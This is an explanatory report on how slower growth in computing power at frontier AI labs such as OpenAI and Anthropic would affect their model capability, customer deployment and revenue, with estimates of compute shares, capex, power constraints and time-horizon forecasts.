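# How slower compute growth would affect AI capability, deployment and revenue

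## How are compute, capability and revenue connected at a frontier lab?

Frontier labs are companies that build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. They depend on compute, the computing power used to develop models and run them for customers. Since 2023 the fastest-growing labs have multiplied their compute three- or fourfold every year, while their models have become much more capable and their revenue has risen steeply. More compute helps labs build more capable models, which help bring in more revenue, which helps pay for more compute. Slower compute growth could therefore slow the growth of capability and revenue, and weak revenue could in time slow the growth of compute.

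### Chips, gigawatts and dollars

Compute comes from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks these chips as the most important physical input to training and running models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

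Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips, because a new chip can do the work of two or more older ones. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, the main chip of the 2023 AI boom. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.8 to 1.7 million, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million. A lab with one million could carry out dozens of training runs at the same time, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

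How useful a chip is for serving customers depends not only on its peak speed but also on how quickly it can move data in and out of memory and exchange it with other chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents can therefore understate growth in the number of customers a lab can serve.

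OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years. It reported the electric power of the data centres it uses, in gigawatts. One gigawatt would supply roughly 800,000 average American homes. Compute grows faster than power because each generation of chips does more with the same electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey of the leading machines, found that performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. OpenAI's power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, so its compute grew about fourfold each year (3 × 1.34 ≈ 4). Epoch got the same result when it converted OpenAI's gigawatts into H100-equivalents, based on the specifications of the chips OpenAI was probably using.

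A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Growth in spending can understate or overstate growth in compute. Chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so a lab that triples its spending in a year gets nearly four times the compute. But spending can also grow faster than compute when scarcity raises prices. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and that increase bought labs no extra compute.

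### What labs use it for

A lab uses its compute for experiments, training and inference. In experiments, researchers try out new designs, data and training methods, often on small models. Training produces the models the lab plans to release, and a single run can occupy a very large number of chips. Inference is the use of those models to serve customers. Each time someone asks Claude or ChatGPT a question, chips compute the answer token by token (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). Epoch estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

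The three uses compete for the same chips. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published in October 2026, described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A chip that is serving customers can't run experiments at the same time, so when compute grows more slowly, a lab has to choose which uses will run short.

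### The compute feedback loop

In *An update on AI’s most important number* (Epoch newsletter, August 2026), Josh You and Lynette Bye describe a "compute feedback loop" in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI". This loop is why they track revenue so closely. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had given the company's version in January, writing in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that "revenue funds the next leap". Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* presented her post as reassurance for investors. OpenAI needs money for data centres, so it has an obvious interest in promoting the idea.

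More compute lets a lab train larger models, train them for longer, and test more ideas before the final training run. According to Epoch, training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. This is good evidence that more compute helps, but it doesn't show by how much, because data and methods were improving too. New compute also takes months to reach customers as a better model, because researchers need the chips before they can start experiments, and the final training run and testing come after that.

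Serving customers is a quicker route from compute to revenue. Anthropic told prospective investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. While demand exceeds supply, an added chip can earn money almost as soon as it is running. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that hardware took about three months after delivery to start earning money. By the end of the year, it had cut this to weeks.

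Computing capacity is valuable only if customers want what runs on it, and better models expand what they want. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar writes that more capable models make better products possible, which increases demand and usage. In software, the clearest recent example, You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In the following quarter, Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion.

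Customers take time to adopt even a model that already exists, which makes this delay the hardest to estimate. According to You and Bye, if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people and firms adopted the current ones. They leave open whether each new level of capability starts a fresh wave of adoption or whether frontier AI as a whole has one market to fill. If each level starts its own wave, a lab that progresses more slowly misses the later waves, but if there is only one market, revenue growth eventually fades however much compute the lab has.

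The last link, from revenue back to compute, depends on investors as well as customers. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025 and took in $4.6 billion of revenue, according to figures collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors covered the difference, and by the end of June 2026 they had put $141.1 billion into the company. They invest on the basis of expected revenue. Epoch's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal based on that expectation. A company set up for the purpose arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The deal was part of a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic had announced when its revenue run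 rate was below $9 billion.

Lenders were due to release that money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrived. Investors in the data centres had to commit earlier, before construction began. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the compute it uses today depends on how much revenue it and its backers expected a year or more ago. One quarter's revenue, whether weak or strong, does little to change the amount of compute due to arrive soon. Anthropic can rent extra capacity at short notice, but it typically pays more per unit.

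Revenue at a frontier lab does not grow in fixed proportion to compute. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, faster than any estimate of their compute growth. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore not necessarily halve the growth rate of revenue.

### From 4x to 2x

Compute grows at "half the speed" when it takes twice as long to reach any given multiple of its starting level. A lab whose compute doubles each year is therefore growing at half the speed of one whose compute quadruples each year, because it needs two years to reach the fourfold increase that the other reaches in one. Comparing their annual percentage growth, 100% and 300%, would wrongly suggest that the first lab is growing at a third of the speed.

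A lab that starts with compute C₀ and multiplies it by g each year will have C₀ × gᵗ after t years. Its growth rate is the natural logarithm of g, so a lab that doubles its compute each year grows at half the rate of one that quadruples it. Annual growth by a factor of 3 is 79% of the quadrupling rate, and growth by a factor of 2.5 is 66%.

The example in the rest of this report is a hypothetical lab whose compute growth slows from 4x a year to 2x. The lab has 1 million H100-equivalents when the slowdown begins.

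| Years after the change | Compute if growth stays at 4x (millions) | Compute if growth falls to 2x (millions) | Slower path as a share of the faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |

The gap between the two paths grows quickly, but the lab on the slower path still adds more compute each year than it did in any year of 4x growth. In the last year of 4x growth, it went from 250,000 units to 1 million, an addition of 750,000. It adds 1 million units in its first year of 2x growth and 2 million in the next.

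The 4x starting point is a round figure for recent annual compute growth at the leading labs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and it cites outside forecasts for the end of 2026 that would mean roughly another quadrupling. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. The compute used for the largest training runs had been growing 4x to 5x a year, though there is less data after early 2025. Much of this evidence depends on one company's disclosures and on assumptions about which chips it used, so 4x is approximate, and it would be too high for the industry as a whole. The slower rate of 2x is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy. OpenAI's plans for 2027 suggest a milder slowdown.

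### Slower growth, no growth and idle chips

"AI slowdown" can refer to quite different events, but here it means slower growth in compute. The industry has already been through one such slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The amount of compute added each year kept rising, and nobody ran out because of the slower growth.

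A halt in compute growth would be much more drastic than a slowdown. The lab could still do research and train new models, but only by moving chips from other work or using them more efficiently. If a lab buys its chips, its compute can keep growing even when its spending stays level. A company that starts with 1 million H100-equivalents and buys 750,000 every year has 1.75 million after one year and 2.5 million after two, though the growth factor shrinks each year. A lab that rents pays each year for all the chips it uses, not just the new ones, so if its spending stays level, its compute grows only as fast as computing gets cheaper.

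Compute can also sit idle for lack of customers. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), Anthropic can't serve its existing demand if chips arrive late, and it pays for unused computers if demand falls short. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute. Observer reports that Anthropic owes about 80% of an earlier, smaller total whether or not customers use the capacity. The lab could use spare chips for research, but it would still have to pay for them.

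A shortage of compute and a shortage of customers both slow revenue growth, so revenue figures alone aren't enough to distinguish them. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and then to about $17 billion in the third, so growth fell from about 145% to 47%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz puts more weight on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' and expects growth to pick up again. Anthropic says it is short of compute, not customers, though a company selling shares would prefer that explanation. One quarter of slower growth is too little evidence to decide between these explanations. If demand did fall short, Anthropic would keep receiving compute for a year or more under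 existing contracts, and its compute growth would slow only after that.

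## Why might the labs' compute growth slow, and when?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the AI industry as a whole, so their share of the world's AI compute has been growing. That share can't exceed 100%, so their growth must eventually slow to the industry's pace. Long construction times, scarce electricity and local opposition to data centres could slow them sooner. The capacity the two labs expect to have in 2027 and 2028 implies slower growth, though the 2028 figure could still rise.

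### How much compute is left to take over

Josh You of Epoch AI made the argument about shares in May 2026. He estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, but buyers hadn't yet installed all of them. About 16 million were running at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. He estimates OpenAI's share of this installed compute at 10% to 15%, and the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15% to 20%.

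In September, Epoch AI published estimates for five leading labs. The last column below divides each central estimate by 16 million.

| Lab | Compute in December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
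| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The five labs together had about 38% of the world's running compute, or about half if only 12 million units were running. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use AI chips for other purposes, such as recommending videos and choosing adverts, and outsiders can only estimate the split.

The rest is the labs' headroom, meaning compute they don't yet use but could take over. It currently goes to smaller AI companies, open models that anyone can download and run, and uses such as image generation, biology and robotics. Cloud companies have promised much of it to other customers under long contracts, so the labs would often have to buy those customers out. The labs have shown they will pay to take over working data centres. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus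 2 and all of Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had been using itself. That is about twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. A lab that grows 4x in a world that grows 3x raises its share by a third every year. You's illustration starts with OpenAI and Anthropic holding 20% between them, so that after t years they hold

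20% × (4/3)ᵗ

By this formula, the labs' share reaches 40% after ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years and 80% after about 4.8 years, or in mid-2028 and late 2030 if we count from the end of 2025. It would pass 100% after 5.6 years, which is impossible, so the labs' growth must fall to the world's rate by then. It would probably fall sooner, because other users need compute too, and the last of them would be the most expensive to outbid.

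The date when the labs' headroom runs out depends heavily on the inputs. If all five labs grew 4x a year from a combined 38% of the world's compute, they would reach 80% in about 2.6 years. If only OpenAI and Anthropic grew that fast, but the world's compute grew 2.3x a year instead of 3x, they would go from 20% to 80% in 2.5 years. Either change moves the date from around 2030 to mid-2028.

After that, labs could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry did too, with each year's new chips providing four times as much compute as the previous year's. A dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, so the industry's capital expenditure (capex), here its spending on chips and data centres, would have to roughly triple annually (4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1). You takes $1 trillion as a possible figure for 2027, close to 1% of the world's economic output. At that rate, capex would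 exceed $9 trillion in 2029. He concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

### What happens if spending stops growing

Suppose the labs have no headroom left and are growing at the world's pace, and the industry's capex then stays flat. The world's compute has just tripled in a year from 10 million units to 30 million, so the industry added 20 million. With the same spending and chips that become 30% more cost-effective each year, it adds 26 million the next year and 34 million the year after. The last column shows what would happen if capex instead kept rising 70% a year, as it has recently at the largest cloud companies.

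| Year | Added with flat capex (millions) | Total (millions) | Growth with flat capex | Growth if capex rises 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 3.0x | 3.0x |
| 1 | 26 | 56 | 1.9x | 2.5x |
| 2 | 34 | 90 | 1.6x | 2.3x |
| 3 | 44 | 134 | 1.5x | 2.3x |

If capex stays flat, annual compute growth falls from 3x to 1.9x in a single year, even though the industry adds more compute than in any previous year. Growth then keeps falling towards 1.3x, the annual rate at which chips become more cost-effective.

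The arithmetic does not account for chips that wear out or become too inefficient to run. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has said that data-centre hardware needs updating every three to five years, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres*. Retiring old chips would make little difference to the total at first. If all of the original 10 million units had been retired by year 3, the total would be 124 million instead of 134 million.

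Even if capex rises 70% a year and chips improve 30% a year, compute growth settles at about 2.2x a year (1.7 × 1.3), well below the 3x of 2025. This estimate may be too low, because the largest cloud companies' capex rose about 70% in 2025, but the compute installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024, rather than 2.2 times.

The slower path in this report's running example, 2x a year, falls between these two cases. To sustain it in the long run, the industry would have to raise capex by about 54% every year (2 / 1.3 ≈ 1.54). Compute growth could therefore fall from 4x to 2x a year while AI investment was still growing very fast by the standards of other industries.

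### Bigger projects take longer

Growth could also slow well before the headroom runs out. In an analysis for Epoch AI using mid-2025 figures, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that scaling slows because larger projects have longer lead times, which they define as the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it.

Edelman and Ho argue that investors don't know how much a vast increase in compute would earn, so few will pay for a thousandfold increase at once. In early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for one stage of the expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. But each stage takes longer to build than the last, so investors have to wait longer each time to see those earnings.

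| What the lab needs | Lab's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

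From these figures, Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI probably had a little over $15 billion worth of compute when they wrote, and the amount was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, a lab would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times they expect it around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold increases, so the lead time grows by only about two years. The total delay is greater because the extra waiting adds up from stage to stage.

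A five-year delay would cut the average growth in the value of a lab's compute from 2.2x a year to about 1.5x. After adjusting for the falling price of computing, growth in the amount of compute would drop from about 2.9x a year to 2x.

Edelman and Ho are confident about the direction of the effect but much less sure of its size. Their best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but when discussing how they might be wrong, they mention 4 months instead of 8. A smaller number would mean a much shorter delay. They also point out that xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Developers could apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for a crash programme. Investors might not need to wait for revenue if tests of AI models became good enough to predict it.

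So far, OpenAI's spending has sped up. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 total and well above the 2.2x trend. Investors and suppliers have also committed to later stages before seeing the results of earlier ones. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has reserved $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that will start between 2028 and 2031. Ordering two to five years ahead fits the long lead times in the table, but it is evidence against the idea that everyone waits for one stage to finish before paying for the next.

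Some projects have also become quicker. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Anthropic's data centres, describes a site in Louisiana where work began in October 2026 and computing is due to start in the second quarter of 2027. The developer, Hut 8, is one of several former bitcoin miners that have supplied Anthropic with sites. These firms hold rights to grid-connected power at places such as old aluminium smelters and failed hydrogen plants. Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, says its factory-built units halve the usual installation time. Such shortcuts help as long as suitable sites with power remain, and developers are likely to use the best ones first.

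### Chips, electricity and permits

Making an AI chip involves fabricating the processor, producing the fast memory that supplies it with data, and packaging the two together. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips. GPUs and memory were scarce in autumn 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. Anthropic's prospectus lists possible shortages of chips and data-centre equipment among the risks to its business, as UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports. The higher rental prices of early 2026 also suggest a shortage, but it isn't clear from prices alone which step caused it.

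Chipmakers can't respond to a shortage quickly. Edelman and Ho estimate that the machines needed to upgrade a factory, which come largely from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. They put the whole upgrade at about two years, including installing the machines and reaching full output. If a chipmaker decided on an upgrade in late 2026, the extra chips would arrive in late 2028. A new factory begun at the same time would open around 2031.

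Electricity is a more immediate problem, even for a company that builds its own generators. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has 89 gas turbines at Colossus 2 that can produce about 2.5 gigawatts. Emissions rules will eventually limit the turbines to about 1.24 gigawatts, and SpaceX's permission to run the extra ones ends in July 2027. SpaceX expects another 1.2 gigawatts from the grid, which would leave it about 300 megawatts short. It has installed 1,377 large batteries that could help fill the gap.

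The labs lack grid connections, while the price of power is hardly an obstacle. Energy analyst Hans Royal calculates that the most advanced labs could pay $12,791 for a megawatt-hour and still earn a return from serving customers, according to Parekh. The usual wholesale price is about $50. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between US states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. A data centre can often connect sooner if its owner agrees to switch it off for a few hours a year when demand peaks.

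Permits have also become a serious concern since the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio after promising to pause new data-centre permits and tighten construction rules. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The three states account for more than 40% of planned US capacity, according to figures from the investment bank Evercore ISI in Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. Veja's *A ressaca eleitoral que ameaça os planos bilionários da OpenAI* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45% of that capacity is in states that might now restrict building, including about a quarter in Texas alone.

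A pause on new data-center permits should reduce capacity mostly after 2027, because many projects already have approval and will continue. Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, is more pessimistic and thinks 25% to 35% of the US capacity due in 2027 could be at risk. His estimate is an informed guess at best, because the governors elected in the midterms had given few details of what they would do. The morning after the vote, OpenAI's leaders discussed whether they would have to lower their expectations for 2027 capacity, a person familiar with the conversation told reporters. By the end of the week, Friar, the company's finance chief, was saying that the expansion would go ahead, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*, but she was raising money at the time and had good reason to sound confident.

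### What the labs' plans imply

OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Outside forecasters expect it to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and its internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, or about 12 by You's interpretation. Parekh reports projections for Anthropic to 2028 from Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction. In the compute columns below, each year's growth is the growth in power multiplied by 1.34, to account for the usual annual improvement in performance per watt.

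| End of year | OpenAI (gigawatts) | OpenAI compute growth | Anthropic (gigawatts) | Anthropic compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 | about 4x | 1.4 | – |
| 2026 | about 5.5 | 3.9x | 5 | 4.8x |
| 2027 | about 12 | 2.9x | 9.5 | 2.5x |
| 2028 | – | – | over 15 | at least 2.1x |

On these figures, compute grows at about 4x or more through 2026, then growth slows at both labs. By 2028, Anthropic's compute would be growing at roughly half its former rate, much like the hypothetical lab whose growth falls from 4x to 2x. Both labs would still add more capacity each year than the year before, though Anthropic might add only slightly more in 2028 than in 2027.

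The 2027 figures are fairly firm because Anthropic buys most of its capacity at least a year ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that it already has $70.7 billion of obligations, mostly for computing, due in the 12 months after September 2026. The 2028 figure is much less certain because Anthropic can still sign contracts for that year. But to quadruple its compute in 2028, it would need about 28 gigawatts by the end of the year, nearly twice what Measured AI projects.

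Gigawatt figures from different sources may also measure different things. The Louisiana site will draw 330 megawatts, but only 245 will be usable for computing. Switching between the two measures in a forecast would make growth look about a third faster or slower than it was.

New contracts could raise the totals. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus, almost as large as its entire planned capacity for 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). SpaceX has about 3 gigawatts and wants to add 10 more in 2027, which would also help Anthropic and Google because they rent capacity from it. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the goal is achievable and has counted sites with room for about 9 gigawatts, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX's AI expansion faces a major electricity challenge*. But a finished building can't run anything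 until it has chips, cooling and a power connection.

Delays, by contrast, would slow compute growth. In July, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) described OpenAI's planned 3.2-gigawatt data centre in Georgia. If 30% (roughly the middle of Gerstner's range) of the 6.5 gigawatts OpenAI is due to add in 2027 slipped into 2028, it would end 2027 with about 10 gigawatts, and its compute growth for the year would fall from 2.9x to about 2.5x.

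This slowdown would begin while the labs still had plenty of room to increase their share of the world's compute. If the plans in the table hold, OpenAI and Anthropic will together have about 34 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. That would be about 24% of the world's total if world compute keeps tripling (to 144 million), or 37% if growth slows as it does in the last column of the capex table (to about 92 million). A slowdown in 2027 or 2028 is therefore more likely to come from the time, money and electricity needed to bring new sites into use. The limit on the labs' share would become important later.

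### Forecasts of growth to 2030, and a warning that came too early

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. Epoch concluded that the largest training runs could keep growing 4x to 5x a year, as they had since 2010, until 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. It found that companies' spending plans matched this trend until 2028. The largest training runs of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts, but labs could spread a run over several sites and add power quickly with solar panels and batteries or with off-grid gas plants. Epoch named a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

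This forecast is about single training runs, which have more room to grow than a lab's total compute. In 2025, one frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it ran. Epoch expected that capacity to grow only 2.3x a year. If runs grow 4.5x a year and don't get longer, one run's share almost doubles annually and reaches about 72% after five years. At 4x a year it would reach 40%, and at 5x it would pass 100%. The training trend might therefore last until about 2030, but it couldn't last much longer without faster growth in the world's chip supply.

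A lab could also keep its training runs growing after growth in its total compute slowed, by diverting chips from experiments and serving customers. Edelman and Ho thought this could sustain 5x growth in training compute for another one to two years. So Epoch's optimism about training runs is compatible with You's warning about the labs' total compute.

Forecasters have predicted a slowdown too early before. In January 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned that a slowdown in compute growth "may have already begun". CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a landmark model of 2012, an average increase of about 5.3x a year. It argued that this growth couldn't last because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and coordinating so many processors was hard. But training compute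 kept growing 4x to 5x a year.

The problems CSET described were real, but companies found the money and the engineering to overcome them. ChatGPT came out ten months later and set off an investment boom in which Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in a year. Companies could also overcome the chip and electricity limits that people warn about today, since high profits give them a strong reason to build more factories and power plants. But in 2022 the industry could multiply its spending many times and still use little of the world's income. Its capex is now approaching 1% of world output, so it has far less room to do that again.

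## How much would slower compute growth slow capability gains?

The labs' plans imply that their compute growth could fall from about 4x a year to nearer 2x by 2028. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the most detailed estimate of the effect on capability in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They conclude that if compute grows half as fast, capability will also grow half as fast. But models have since improved faster than compute growth can explain, so the effect may be smaller than they estimated. The slowdown could still delay the hardest milestones by years.

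### Measuring capability in hours of human work

Whitfill and his co-authors measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In its update of the metric, METR (2026) put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 4 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes.

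The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, is much shorter than the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found a gap of about 5x, but it can be much larger for a single model. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A company can't necessarily hand over every task of either length, because some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, according to METR's note on the metric's limitations (2026).

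The pace of improvement depends on where the trend line starts. The last column below converts METR's doubling times into annual growth.

| Models released | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

Whitfill and his co-authors used the long-term trend in AI models' time horizons, which METR rounds to a doubling every seven months. Over the same years, OpenAI's compute for research and development (R&D), including both experiments and training, grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons.

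### Two equations

The first equation relates a model's time horizon to the resources that went into training it:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the lab's algorithms. A doubles when better methods let the lab get the same result from half the compute. A × C is therefore the lab's effective compute, and F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

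The second equation describes how algorithms improve. Economists use the same form to model how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast A rises. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. When β is high, a lab has to keep increasing its experiments to improve by the same percentage each year.

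Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic quality, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute E grows quickly, the top of this fraction rises faster than the bottom, so algorithms improve faster. That makes the bottom rise faster too, until both rise at the same rate. Algorithmic quality then grows at a steady rate, λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at recent rates of compute growth, the growth rate of algorithmic quality closes half of any gap from this steady rate in only months.

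So when experimental compute grows more slowly, algorithmic progress slows as well. A slowdown therefore affects capability twice, once through smaller training runs and again through fewer experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, the combined result is:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If γ and λ/β stay constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to g, so halving g halves that growth rate. The argument for a constant γ is that time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If γ had been rising or falling, the horizon trend would have curved.

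The paper estimates γ at 0.454, which means a tenfold increase in effective compute raises the time horizon 2.8-fold, and it cites an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the formula's exponent on compute growth is 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or 0.885. If the hypothetical lab's compute grew 4x a year, its time horizon would grow 3.4x a year (4^0.885) and double every 6.8 months, close to METR's long trend. If compute growth fell to 2x a year, the time horizon would grow 1.85x a year and double every 13.6 months.

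### What the equations leave out

The second equation has no term for researchers, which implies that only experiments limit the pace of research. It therefore leaves out the possibility that AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more compute. In an appendix, the paper adds a term for human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6x a year. If hiring continues at that pace while compute growth halves, the growth of time horizons falls by about 45% instead of 50%. For a lab whose compute growth slows from exactly 4x to 2x, the same formula gives 43%. If the lab also hires more slowly, which is plausible when money is short, the reduction is closer to 50%.

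The main result also assumes that training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute. A lab could soften the slowdown for a while by giving training a larger share. Suppose training starts with 10% and keeps growing 4x a year while total R&D compute only doubles each year. By the equations above, the time horizon would grow about 2.4x in the first year and 2.2x in the second, instead of 1.85x. But training would then use 40% of R&D compute, and a third year of 4x growth would take it to 80%, leaving less for experiments than the year before. Edelman and Ho's estimate that diverting chips could keep training compute growing for another one to two years looks reasonable on this arithmetic.

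Finally, the equations omit the months it takes for new chips to yield a better model. Because of this delay, capability would keep growing at its old pace for a while after compute growth slowed.

### A test on two families of models

If γ is constant, each tenfold increase in training compute should multiply the time horizon by the same amount among models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and his co-authors tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each is a family of models in several sizes, trained by nearly the same methods but with very different amounts of compute.

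The analysis fitted a single slope to 30 data points, each giving one model's time horizon on one benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks (R² = 0.906). The fit was good across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest models did slightly worse than it predicted.

One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, so the ratio of text to model size varied and some models used their training compute more efficiently than others. The paper corrects for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained an equally good text predictor. The correction raised the R² to 0.949, but some of the levelling off remained.

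The result supports the first equation, but the evidence is thin. It covers only two model families, and the authors inferred Qwen's time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They ran Llama on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. Both families date from 2024, before labs began to rely heavily on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

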